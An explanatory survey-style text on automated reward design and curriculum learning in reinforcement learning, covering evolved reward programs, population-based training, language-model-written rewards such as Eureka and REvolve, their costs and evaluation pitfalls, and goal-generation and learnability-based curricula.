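The first instruction, `thirsty`, puts 1 on the stack if the agent is thirsty and 0 otherwise, and the last multiplies that number by −0.04. The reward is −0.04 when the agent is thirsty and zero when it isn't. If a mutation deletes `thirsty`, only −0.04 is left on the stack, so the multiplication does nothing and the reward is always −0.04. If a mutation replaces `thirsty` with the agent's horizontal position, the reward falls as the agent moves to the right. Most mutations are useless, but the mutated programs all run, so the search can train an agent on each one and score it.

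Niekum tested PushGP on the grid with food and water. When programs took only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved reward beat the best one from the earlier exhaustive search. The exhaustive search had tried only a fixed list of values, whereas a program could compute values in between. Adding the agent's horizontal and vertical position as inputs produced a slightly better reward. Position may have helped because food and water are always in corners, even though the corners changed from one environment to the next. The search with four inputs took about ten generations to overtake the one with two.

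In other runs, Niekum added two or four inputs that were random numbers, and this slowed the search relatively little. Reward programs that use these inputs give the agent misleading feedback, so they should usually score worse and die out. This is encouraging for larger problems, where designers may not know which variables matter. Still, handling a few irrelevant inputs on a tiny grid is much easier than handling the hundreds of readings that describe a simulated humanoid.

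*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) proposes that searching for a reward is most useful when agents face different environments, when the environment changes during learning, or when agents have short lives. According to W. Langdon's notes in his genetic programming bibliography, the improvements were slight in an unchanging environment and larger in the other two cases. This fits the explanation that evolved rewards help limited agents.

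*Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 master's thesis from Brno University of Technology, explores using genetic programming to write extra rewards that make learning faster and more stable.

### Tables of rewards for game events

Games already record many events that matter, so a designer can list them and use the search to set the reward for each. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this at the AI company DeepMind for Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

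A win gives an agent very little feedback on the thousands of actions it takes in a game. Each agent therefore had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the opponents' flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base. The table is another list of weights. Unlike AutoRL, this search changed the weights while the agents were learning.

The search used population-based training, in which weak agents copy stronger ones and continue learning. Thirty agents learned in parallel by playing with and against each other on randomly generated maps. The search scored agents by their probability of winning. When a weak agent copied a stronger one, it also copied that agent's reward table, and the system then randomly changed the table and the learning settings.

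Because the tables kept changing, the agents' goals changed as the agents improved. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag had a large weight. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. The agents also defended their base more often towards the end. AutoRL can't find a schedule like this, because each of its agents keeps the same reward weights throughout training.

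The trained agents won more often than strong human players. Baseline agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, and those with a hand-tuned reward improved but levelled off below strong human players. So the agents clearly needed more frequent feedback than wins and losses. It is less clear how much they gained from evolving that feedback, because the full agents differed from these baselines in other ways, such as having a network with a memory that processed the game at two speeds. Measuring the effect of the evolved tables requires comparing agents that are otherwise the same.

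### Winning, losing and cooperating at Pong

Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, studied a problem small enough to check every candidate reward function. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The researchers divided the screen into three regions and gave each a value of 0 or 1, which the agent received as its reward while the ball was in that region, so there were eight possible reward functions. They used three outer scores: points won, points lost, and how long play continued before either side lost a point.

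They began with three of the eight rewards. After every million training steps, they tested each agent for 100,000 steps and removed the worst reward for each outer score. They also added untried rewards, two at a time, until they had used all eight. These rewards survived:

| Outer score | Ball behind the opponent | Ball between the paddles | Ball behind the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
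| Losing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperating | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The search found the reward for winning at Pong that a person would probably have written, but for losing it chose a reward that is always zero. The agent learned nothing from this reward, but an agent that can't play Pong loses nearly every point anyway. Agents trained on four other rewards lost almost as often. After 8 million steps, all five had lost between 1,370 and 1,382 points in their test, so the choice among them was close to arbitrary. A reward can therefore survive the search without teaching the agent anything. A designer can check for this by including a zero reward among the candidates.

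The reward for cooperating is also unexpected, since the agent receives it for scoring a point as well as for keeping the ball in play. The obvious reward, which the agent receives only while the ball is between the paddles, worked just as well. In the full table of results, play lasted about 187 steps per point on average with either reward.

### What a search costs

The total number of training runs is candidates per generation × generations × runs per candidate. A small search with 16 candidates, 5 generations and one run per candidate needs 80 runs. Results also depend on the *random seed*, which determines the agent's initial network and the chance events in training. Training each candidate with five seeds to account for this raises the total to 400 runs.

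One of AutoRL's navigation agents took about 12 hours to train. At that speed, 80 runs would take 40 days on one machine, and 400 runs would take 200 days. With enough machines, all the runs in a generation could happen at once and finish in 12 hours, so a search could use larger generations, or more seeds for more reliable scores, without taking longer. But five generations would still take 60 hours, because each one depends on the scores of the one before.

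AutoRL trained 1,000 agents for a total of 12,000 hours, or 500 days. Chiang and colleagues ran 100 agents at a time and finished in 12 days. They acknowledge that the method is inefficient but consider the computation justified for navigation, where the trained policy worked in new buildings and on a real robot without further tuning.

Instead of using evolutionary search, one can improve a reward function by following a gradient of the agent's fitness. In a University of Massachusetts technical report, Barto (2010) started from random rewards and found good ones this way on the food-and-water and box grids. The method is better suited to reward functions defined by weights than to those written as programs.

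### Savings that favour quick rewards

A search can also save time by stopping the least promising runs early. Suppose it trains 16 candidates for an eighth of a full run and keeps the best eight. It trains those up to a quarter of a run and keeps four, trains those up to half a run and keeps two, and lets the last two finish. This takes as much training as 5 full runs instead of 16, or 25 instead of 80 over five generations.

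The catch is that the agents' ranking after an eighth of a run may differ from their ranking at the end. The Pong study has data on this, because its authors also trained an agent that got a reward only for scoring a point. This is similar to the evolved reward for winning, which pays on every step while the ball is behind the opponent, but it gives feedback less often. The agents scored these numbers of points in each test:

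| Training steps (millions) | Evolved reward | Reward only for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 312 | 62 |
| 3 | 141 | 0 |
| 4 | 284 | 256 |
| 5 | 341 | 433 |
| 7 | 394 | 577 |
| 9 | 505 | 482 |

At 3 million steps, the agent trained only on scoring kept its paddle near the bottom of the screen and hardly ever hit the ball. A search that stopped there would have rejected its reward, which was well ahead at 7 million steps. Muszyński and colleagues calculate that this reward would miss the final round of their search 39% of the time. The time of the test can decide which reward wins, but the numbers don't establish which is better, because each column comes from a single agent and the order changes again by 9 million steps.

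Using AutoRL, Faust and colleagues found that some agents with evolved rewards improved more slowly than the baselines and reached their best performance only late in training, so early stopping could have removed them. In contrast, Chiang and colleagues, who also used AutoRL, found that they could have ended training sooner for the best path-following agent after both searches.

Favouring reward functions that produce quick results is a mistake only if the final agent will train for longer than the candidates did. If both train for the same time, a reward function that helps only after training ends is useless. For example, if a search gave Sorg's agents, which ate worms or fish, 25,000 steps, it would select a reward function that leads to worms, even if the final agents would live for 50,000 steps and could do much better by learning to fish.

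Inheriting a trained policy saves even more training than early stopping, since new candidates don't have to relearn the basics. The Capture the Flag agents played hundreds of thousands of games, and the system didn't have to restart the population each time it changed a reward table. But a changed table has to improve an agent's results before the next comparison. If it makes the agent practise defence and lose some matches while it learns, the system may replace that agent before the practice helps it win. Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness as a limitation of their method.

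Inheritance also changes which rewards train an agent fastest. A beginner needs a reward that gets it to the flag, while an agent that can already reach the flag may improve faster with a reward for defending. A designer who wants to train another agent from scratch may therefore need the whole sequence of reward tables, not just the last one.

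## What changes when a language model writes the candidate rewards?

Niekum's search changed reward programs at random, and most of the changes were useless. A large language model has learned from text and code, so it can write a whole reward program from a description in ordinary language and then revise it as a programmer might. Searches that use language models need fewer candidates. AutoRL trained 1,000 agents to set the weights of a few reward terms, while searches with language models typically train about a hundred and have to find both the terms and their weights.

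### The loop in Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that most later methods modify. They tested it with GPT-4 on 29 simulated robot tasks. One search goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the agent can observe and do, without any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 reward programs, each without seeing the others.
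3. An agent trains on each program that runs, and a task metric scores the trained agent.
4. The program with the highest score goes back into the prompt, along with statistics from its training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of that program, and the cycle repeats.

After five rounds, the search has tried 80 programs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, or 400 programs per task. Some programs crash, which is one reason to write so many at once. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 ran.

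Each program has to return its terms separately as well as their total, and the prompt lists how every term changed during training, because the task metric alone doesn't show what is wrong with a reward. If a term for staying upright is at its maximum from the start while a term for moving forward stays at zero, that suggests which one to change. Ma and colleagues call this *reward reflection*. When they gave GPT-4 only the task metric's values, results on nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator were 28.6% lower on average.

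One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In simplified form, GPT-4's first attempt was:

```
rotation = exp(-20 * rot_diff)
distance = min_distance
reward   = rotation + distance
```

Here `rot_diff` is zero when the object has the right orientation, and `min_distance` is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. After several revisions, the program was:

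```
rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)
distance = clip(exp(-10 * min_distance), 0, 1)
penalty  = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0
reward   = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * penalty
```

The first version rewards the agent for keeping its fingers away from the object, which is almost certainly a mistake. The revision instead gives more reward when a finger is close. It also makes the rotation term stricter, lowering it from 0.14 to 0.05 at a `rot_diff` of 0.1.

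The new penalty also looks like a mistake. `spin` is how fast the object is turning, and a penalty for spinning should grow with speed. This one shrinks, from 0.2 per step just above the threshold of 0.5 to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. Nothing in the loop checks whether a term does what it is named for. A program survives if the agent trained on it scores well, though a person who reads the code can spot the oddity.

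### Who supplies the score?

In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote the candidate rewards, but the people who built the benchmarks had supplied the measure used to choose between them. On some tasks this measure was a quantity such as forward speed, and on the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands it was success or failure.

Eureka's rewards did better than the benchmarks' hand-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, even though the learning settings had been tuned for the hand-written ones. But the benchmarks' designers are unlikely to have tried 400 versions of each reward, as Eureka did. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the hand-written ones, and a few that correlated negatively did much better than them.

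A high score did not guarantee behaviour that people liked. In a separate test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and told GPT-4 what to improve. The resulting agent ran a bit slower than the one the metric had selected, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the slower one.

*REvolve* uses human judgement as the outer score throughout. It argues that a designer who could write a good measure of the task could probably write a good reward just as easily. This argument is weak for opening a door, because it is easy to check whether the door is open but hard to learn from that check alone. It is stronger for driving, where people recognize good driving but struggle to write down everything it involves.

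In each generation, ten people each compared 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips showing agents trained on different rewards. The Elo system, also used to rank chess players, turned these choices into a score for each reward. The evaluators also ticked boxes for what an agent did well or badly, and GPT-4 received this feedback when it revised the reward. The search ran for seven generations of 16 rewards, with the population split into 13 groups that occasionally exchanged members. A new reward stayed if its score was at least its group's average.

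New evaluators then judged the best agents. In the driving task, the agent from *REvolve* had a rating of 1,575, compared with 1,586 for a human driver, 1,499 for a version of Eureka that also used human feedback, and 1,397 for an expert's reward. Agents trained from scratch on the same evolved reward in heavier traffic lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Yet their scores on a hand-written measure of driving quality were close, at 0.68 for the agents and 0.75 for the human, which supports having people watch the driving. But people who watch for half a minute will usually miss a fault that appears once an hour.

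Other methods take the outer score from elsewhere. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) evolves reward code to explain experts' recorded behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a racing study in which one model turned video clips into text and a language model picked the better driver from the descriptions. A person gave feedback only on the winner. Bolouri and colleagues also use a language model to vary rewards, but without a task metric.

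### Giving the model more to work with

In Eureka, each round builds on the best program from the round before. If all 16 new programs are worse than their parent, the next round starts from one of those worse programs. Chang and colleagues avoid this with their pool of the five best rewards from the whole search. They also give the language model, Qwen3-Max, three different sets of instructions:

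- The *explorer* sees two rewards from the pool and writes something deliberately different.
- The *guardian* makes small, cautious changes to the best reward, such as rescaling a term that dominates the others.
- The *evolver* combines two rewards from the pool and varies the result.

The first round has no roles. In the second, 12 of the 16 candidates come from the explorer, and by the fifth, half come from the guardian and half from the evolver. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, the explorer's rewards averaged a score of 4.9, compared with 18.8 for the guardian's and 17.7 for the evolver's. The explorer's scores also varied most, as its instructions would suggest. Removing any one role made the final results worse on both tasks where Chang and colleagues tried it.

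The pool of rewards that the model revises has to stay small. For a four-legged robot, the final speed score was 7.3 with a pool of five and 3.8 with a pool of 16. A larger pool lets in weaker rewards, so the model uses more of its fixed number of attempts revising them.

*EvoNav* saves training time instead. It evolves eight rewards for a robot that has to cross a space with up to 20 moving people. The search first screens rewards on stored trajectories for ten generations, then trains small policies for 8,000 steps each over 16 rounds. Only the last three rounds use full training of 10 million steps, so the whole search needs 24 full runs. In these later stages, the language model ranks the rewards using a list of measurements, including success rate, travel time and distance from people. The designers choose the measurements but don't assign them fixed weights.

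The trained robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, compared with 91.4% for CARD (another automated method), 89.4% for the hand-written reward of a navigation system called CrowdNav++, and 86.7% for Eureka, all with the same network and training procedure. The collision rate fell from 7.9% with the hand-written reward to 4.5%. But the robot also spent more time where people were about to walk, and the measure of this rose from 4.18 to 7.71. The simulated people ignore the robot, whereas real people would have to step aside or might be annoyed, and the success rate measures neither effect.

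Most of the improvement in the success rate came before full training. The rate was 90.1% after screening on stored trajectories, 92.9% after short training runs and 93.2% after full training. The main effect of the last stage was fewer collisions and more timeouts. In another comparison in the same paper, the hand-written reward scored 84.3%, about five points lower than in the main results, so the generated reward's four-point lead in the main results is hard to interpret.

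### Changing rewards while agents learn

*LaRes* trains a population of agents, each on its own reward program, and revises the rewards during training. From time to time, the language model rewrites the less successful rewards using the best one, and their agents restart from a copy of the best agent. The Capture the Flag system worked similarly, but it randomly changed numbers in a table instead of having a language model rewrite code.

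The agents also share a store of experience. Each record contains the state and action from one step, so any reward program can compute a new reward for it. An agent can therefore learn from steps another agent took while training on a different reward. This works only with learning algorithms that can use old experience, such as SAC. When agents inherit trained policies, it is already hard to tell which reward is responsible for an agent's performance, and shared experience makes it harder.

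### A model that plans its own trials

Each of these methods uses a fixed rule to choose which past candidates the language model sees. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) argue that such rules waste information that takes a lot of computation to produce. They examined 684 candidates from a tree search on seven two-handed tasks and found that 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. A reward that fails can still be informative, for instance if its training record shows that the agent learned to reach an object but not to grasp it.

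In the ARBO method, the language model can run commands and search files. It can access every past reward, score, training curve and error message, and it keeps notes on what may have gone wrong. It chooses which records to read, then writes the next batch of rewards. The program that trains and scores agents runs elsewhere, so the model can't change the results.

Part of the search still follows a fixed rule. The model is instructed to try new designs for the first five rounds, then to improve the best reward, and to try new designs again if 20 rounds pass without progress. In a power-grid control task, removing the instruction to explore eliminated most of the gain, as did replacing the whole system with an ordinary coding agent.

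With 128 candidates per search, ARBO reached a mean success rate of 0.918 on ten two-handed tasks. This is about 16% higher than the rate for Eureka, the best of the five other methods. The 29.9% improvement that Li and colleagues report is relative to the average of all five. The gain was larger on the power grid, where most other methods failed to keep the grid running through any of the 16 four-week scenarios. On traffic lights, where the agent gets feedback about delays at every step, all the methods performed similarly.

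The methods had the same number of training runs, but ARBO processed about 177,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input per candidate, 45 times as many as Eureka. The extra processing may be worthwhile when a training run takes an hour or two. The benefit also depends on the language model, and one that could not reason at length before answering produced almost no gain.

### What does evolution itself contribute?

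Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model does well simply because it gets many attempts. They had GPT-4 write 32 rewards without revising any of them. The best of these did worse than the best reward from two rounds of Eureka, which also took 32 attempts. This is direct evidence that revision helps, but it covers only two of Eureka's five rounds.

Results from Chang and colleagues allow a similar comparison, because they varied both the number of rounds and the number of candidates in each:

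| Rounds × candidates | Total | Four-legged robot | Hand turning an object | Two-handed pen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 0.39 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 0.60 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 0.65 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 0.75 |

Forty candidates over five rounds did at least as well as 48 over three. When training runs are limited, revising more often seems better than trying more rewards at once. The top row doesn't isolate the effect of independent sampling, though, because a search with one round also never uses the three roles.

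*REvolve* argues that Eureka isn't evolutionary at all, because it keeps only one program to revise and discards the rest. A greedy search like this can get stuck improving a design that will never be very good, while a population preserves alternatives. *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps alternatives in a tree, where each revision branches off the reward it changed. To choose where to branch next, it weighs how well a part of the tree has scored against how little the search has tried that part. The weight on untried parts shrinks to zero as the budget runs out.

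Two papers compared these approaches and ranked them in nearly opposite orders. Both papers used a version of *REvolve* with an automatic score instead of human judges. In the two middle columns, a hand-written reward scores 1.

| Method | Chang and colleagues, six tasks | Same, without the cabinet task | Li and colleagues, success rate on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka (greedy) | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.792 |
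| *REvolve* (population) | 1.85 | 1.19 | 0.655 |
| *RF-Agent* (tree) | 2.15 | 1.26 | 0.707 |
| The paper's own method | 2.49 | 1.36 | 0.918 |

The large differences in the first column come mostly from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The hand-written reward scored only 0.123 on it and the method of Chang and colleagues scored 1, so this task counts as 8.1 in their average. The second column leaves it out, and the gaps shrink. (By the paper's formula, *REvolve*'s scores on the six tasks average 1.97, not 1.85, but the order stays the same.)

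Several differences between the papers could explain the disagreement. They used different language models and different tasks. Chang and colleagues allowed 80 candidates per search, and Li and colleagues allowed 128. Li and colleagues also gave Eureka four candidates per round, so it had 32 rounds of revision, while the original Eureka had five. A greedy search with more rounds has more chances to recover from a bad round. That the number of rounds mattered is a guess, and testing it would require running the same methods with the same model while changing only the batch size.

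*REvolve* compared evolutionary operators within a single method. In the driving task, combining two rewards worked better than changing one, and using both operators worked best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* explains that R*, another method that Li and colleagues tested, makes a quarter of its candidates without a language model, by copying a term from one reward into another, and fits the numbers in a reward separately. R* had the lowest average of the five other methods in Li and colleagues' comparison, but they had to write their own version of it because there was no official code.

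The evidence for revising rewards in light of training results is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that a population beats a greedy search is weak. ARBO's results suggest that a capable model may do better if it can choose which past results to use. All four papers that compared their own new method with Eureka after 2023 ranked that method first, which is another reason to wait for independent comparisons.

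### Simulators, seeds and remembered rewards

All of these scores come from simulators. *REvolve* mentions a follow-up to Eureka that got a physical four-legged robot to balance, so rewards found this way can transfer to physical robots, but simulated results are weak evidence of how often they do.

The number of repetitions is also small. One generation of the driving task in *REvolve* took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, and the paper's results rest on two random seeds. Li and colleagues ran every search with a single training seed. The success rates in the table are the highest each search found, and the highest of 128 noisy scores is partly luck. Li and colleagues did retrain the winning rewards on five other seeds to draw learning curves, and Chang and colleagues also retrained their final rewards on five seeds. Retraining shows how reliable a given reward is, but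 not whether a second search would find one as good.

Language models may also have been trained on the benchmarks and their hand-written rewards, since both are public. Ma and colleagues argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned them well, because the benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when its training data ended. This argument doesn't apply to studies that use newer models on the same benchmarks. Those models may have been trained on Eureka's rewards as well, since Ma and colleagues committed to publishing them.

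*REvolve* renamed the variables in the code and left out the simulator's name, which makes it harder for the language model to recall a program word for word. But the model can probably still recognize the task of making a humanoid run without falling over. A stronger test would use new robots or tasks for which nobody has published a reward. Without one, it is hard to know how much of a search's success comes from the results of training agents and how much from information the model already had.

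## When do generated goals form a curriculum?

In the searches described so far, the agent kept practising the same task while the search changed its reward. Another approach keeps the reward fixed and changes the tasks the agent practises, as a teacher might set addition before algebra. *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* (2020) defines a curriculum as a sequence of tasks ⟨m₁, m₂, …, mₗ⟩ taken from a set of candidates. The designer also names a final task, which the sequence should help the agent learn faster or better.

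Training tasks form a curriculum as long as the final target stays fixed while the tasks change, whether they come from an evolutionary search or any other source. A generated goal can break this condition, because an agent that still trains on it at the end may have learned to do something other than the target task.

### Three ways to change a maze

Suppose a robot has to get from the entrance of a maze to the exit. It receives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing anywhere else. An untrained robot almost never reaches the exit, so it has almost no reward to learn from.

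One remedy is to start the agent close to the goal and move the start further away as the agent improves, as in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes an earlier version of this idea, "learning from easy missions", which counted a robot as closer to its goal if the goal looked larger in its camera. The goal and the reward stay the same throughout, so the sequence of starting points is a curriculum.

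Another remedy is to move the goal. The robot starts at the entrance and is rewarded for reaching a nearby square, then one further in. Each new goal is a new reward function, so a square that earned 1 under the previous goal may earn nothing under the next. This is still a curriculum if the designers decided in advance what the robot must be able to do at the end, such as reach the exit or reach any square on request. If they didn't, the robot may become good at something useless, such as walking to a dead end.

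The third remedy is an evolved bonus for exploration. Say the search adds 0.02 for each square the robot enters for the first time in an episode. Without discounting, the shortest route of 20 squares earns 1.4, while a robot that wanders through 60 different squares before leaving earns 2.2. The maze, start and exit are unchanged, but the best policy is now a detour. The bonus has changed the agent's target, even if the outer score still counts only exits. If the bonus shrinks to zero before training ends, the change is temporary, because the agent finishes on the original reward.

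Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues ran into this problem in Minecraft (*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, 2021). They asked an agent to fetch one of 107 items within five minutes, and counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time. When requests were chosen at random and only the requested item earned a reward, the agent learned 17 items. A bonus for any newly collected item, requested or not, raised this to 43. But the agent could earn more by gathering easy items than by attempting the hard one it had been asked for. Removing the bonus for items the agent already fetched on request more than 10% of the time raised the total to about 70.

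### Goals that the agent sometimes reaches

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) studies goals that change during training. Each goal g is a place, and its reward function gives 1 when the agent comes within a set distance of g and 0 otherwise. Because the episode ends on success, the expected return for g equals the probability of reaching it in time. The agent's final task is to do well on *coverage*, the average of this probability over all the goals it could be asked to reach. This objective stays fixed during training, so the generated goals form a curriculum even though the reward function keeps changing.

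Each round of the method, called Goal GAN, goes like this:

1. A generator proposes 200 goals. Another 100 come from a store of earlier goals, so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach them.
2. The agent trains on these goals.
3. The method computes the agent's success rate on each goal and labels the goal suitable if the rate is between 0.1 and 0.9.
4. The generator trains on the labels, so that it produces more goals like the suitable ones.

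The generator is one of two networks in a *generative adversarial network*. It turns random numbers into goals, while the other network, the discriminator, learns to tell suitable goals from the rest. The generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator classifies as suitable. The two networks are trained against each other, and neither is rewarded when the agent fails.

The exact bounds hardly matter because the success rate of most goals comes from at most four attempts. The lowest rate above zero is therefore 0.25, and any lower bound below that gives the same labels. In practice, the rule keeps the goals that the agent has both reached and missed at least once. The labels are noisy with so few attempts. For example, if the agent reaches a goal 10% of the time, it fails four attempts in a row with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the method will usually reject that goal as too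 hard.

In the main experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach any given point in an open square and in a U-shaped maze. Florensa's group compared Goal GAN with several other ways to choose goals, with ten runs of each. Choosing goals uniformly at random did very poorly, because most of them were unreachable or too far away for the current policy. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal didn't help, and the robot learned to stand still. Asymmetric self-play, which trains a second agent to set the goals, did better, as did SAGG-RIAC, an older method that divides the space of goals into regions. Goal GAN learned faster than all of these.

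Only about 20% of the generated goals were of suitable difficulty, yet the robot learned nearly as fast as with a much less efficient method that sampled goals at random and kept only the suitable ones. Without labels marking which goals were suitable, the generator imitated every goal from the previous round. The goals still spread outwards because the method adds random noise to the generator's output, but the robot learned more slowly, probably because the goals no longer spread at the pace of its progress.

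In a maze with several branching paths, a simple moving point's coverage rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth. But when the point only had to move in a straight line, it solved the task perfectly when trained with the plain distance penalty. A curriculum of this kind is worth using when the obvious feedback misleads the agent, as it did in the U-shaped maze.

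### Success rate or change in success rate?

The two bounds treat a goal with a success rate of 0.15 the same as one with 0.5. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves the level. The score comes from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Within the bounds of 0.1 and 0.9? |
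|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | no |

In the formula p(1 − p), p can be read as the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p as how much the agent can still improve. The product is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) prefers this reading. If the outcome hardly varies, the level is either too easy or too hard.

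With its default settings, the method of Rutherford and colleagues tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of the agent's practice comes from these levels and half from new random ones. The researchers trained a simulated robot to cross mazes and compared their method with purely random practice and with methods that select levels by estimated regret. All the methods did about equally well on average over 10,000 random solvable mazes, but the learnability method did best when the researchers retested each method on the mazes where it had done worst. Their method needs many extra test runs, which took little time in their fast simulator. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses learnability to choose levels.

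The other common criterion is *learning progress*, the recent change in the success rate. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) takes the term from a 2007 paper by Oudeyer and colleagues and explains why one needs such a measure at all. Ideally, one would practise whatever most improves performance on the final task, but it is usually too expensive to measure that for every piece of practice. Kanitscheider and colleagues compute learning progress as

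LP = |p_fast − p_slow|

where p_fast is a running average of recent results and p_slow is a smoothed version of p_fast that lags behind it. Other methods compare two successive stretches of training, as in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), or fit a straight line to the latest success rates and use its slope, as in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026). *OMNI* (2023) first corrects each success rate for how often random actions would succeed.

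All of these need a lot of data. If the agent's true success rate stays at 0.5 and is estimated from four attempts before an update and four after, the measured change has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Averaging over a longer period reduces this noise, but the method then takes longer to detect that a task has become learnable.

In a case from the Minecraft study, learnability and learning progress favour different tasks. The agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate can't exceed 0.2, even once it has nothing left to learn. The task's learnability then stays at 0.16, while its learning progress falls to zero. If the success rate on a task with a new tool has just risen from 0.01 to 0.05, that task's learnability is only 0.0475, but its learning progress is about 0.04. Ranking by learnability would therefore select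 the jungle planks over the tool, and ranking by learning progress would do the reverse. Rutherford's group restrict their method to deterministic environments, where chance can't cap the success rate.

Choosing tasks by learning progress can also leave out useful ones. An agent's success rate on a neglected task may stay at 0.5 even though a little practice would improve it. A method that relies on learning progress therefore has to keep trying tasks that currently show none. Kanitscheider's group gave 90% of the practice to roughly the top 20% of tasks and the rest to the others.

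With this curriculum added to the shrinking bonus, the Minecraft agent learned 82 items instead of about 70. Because the formula uses an absolute value, it also counts declines, which brings a task back into practice as soon as the agent starts to forget it. A version that counted only improvements reached 79 items, but its agent repeatedly practised on the surface, forgot most of what it could do underground, and then had to relearn it. The researchers plotted only one run for each method, since a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report that results varied little between runs. On the four-legged robot, where Florensa and colleagues also tried learning progress, it worked about as well as the two bounds, so the choice between them probably matters most when chance limits success or when the agent forgets easily.

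### Recombining the agent's failures

All of these criteria decide which tasks to keep, but they don't generate the candidates. Random sampling works while suitable levels are common. According to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), it becomes very inefficient when levels have many adjustable parts, especially once the agent is good enough that few random levels challenge it. An evolutionary search can instead start from levels that are already useful.

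Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, did this for agents that already succeed about 90% of the time but keep failing in rare situations. One of their tasks is an obstacle course with stairs, pits and walls for a two-legged walker. The simulator normally builds each course from random numbers. Their method stores these numbers as a list, which serves as the course's genes, and runs an evolutionary search before each round of training:

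1. It generates 100 random courses and tests the current policy on them.
2. It adds the courses on which the walker failed to a training set.
3. It makes new courses by swapping random sections between two failed ones. With probability 0.1, it also swaps in a section of a random course.
4. It tests the new courses and repeats until it has 300 failures, and then the agent trains on those.

The lists can grow or shrink, and for the walker they became 10 to 15 times longer during training. The paper says that shorter lists are more likely to become parents, so that courses keep only the parts that cause failure. However, the formula in the paper favours longer lists.

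On random courses, the walker's failure rate fell from 10.2% with ordinary training to 4.0%. The failure rate of a lunar lander with engine faults fell from 5.2% to 0.6%, and the rates on the other three tasks fell by a little under half. Average rewards barely changed (the walker's rose from 292 to 304), because a few crashes hardly affect an average over many good runs.

The most informative results come from removing parts of the method. The last column gives the average number of changes needed to turn one training course into the next.

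| Training courses for the walker | Failure rate | Distance between courses |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.0% | 10.6 |
| No mutation | 8.5% | 10.4 |
| Ordinary random courses | 10.2% | 22.7 |
| No crossover | 17.6% | 20.9 |
| Random courses that the walker fails | 24.5% | 23.3 |
| One failed course, repeated | 33.3% | 0 |

Training the walker on randomly found courses that it had failed worked much worse than not selecting courses, so it isn't enough for tasks to be hard. Crossover produces courses that share sections, and what the walker learns on one probably helps on the next. But if the courses are all the same, it learns too little about other courses. These results come from at most three runs per method, but the differences are large.

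Training on failures can work even though a level with p = 0 has no learnability. The argument for p(1 − p) assumes that the agent gets a reward only for success, but the walker also earns reward for moving forward before it falls. A single failure also doesn't mean that p is zero, since the walker may complete the same course on its next attempt.

### Mutation or a learned generator?

Mutation needs only one good level to start from, whereas a generator needs labelled examples in every round. Goal GAN also needs some before the first round, which it gets by recording where the untrained agent goes. But a generator can use the goals labelled unsuitable to learn which regions to avoid. A simple mutation operator will keep proposing the same kind of bad level, and the search has to test each one.

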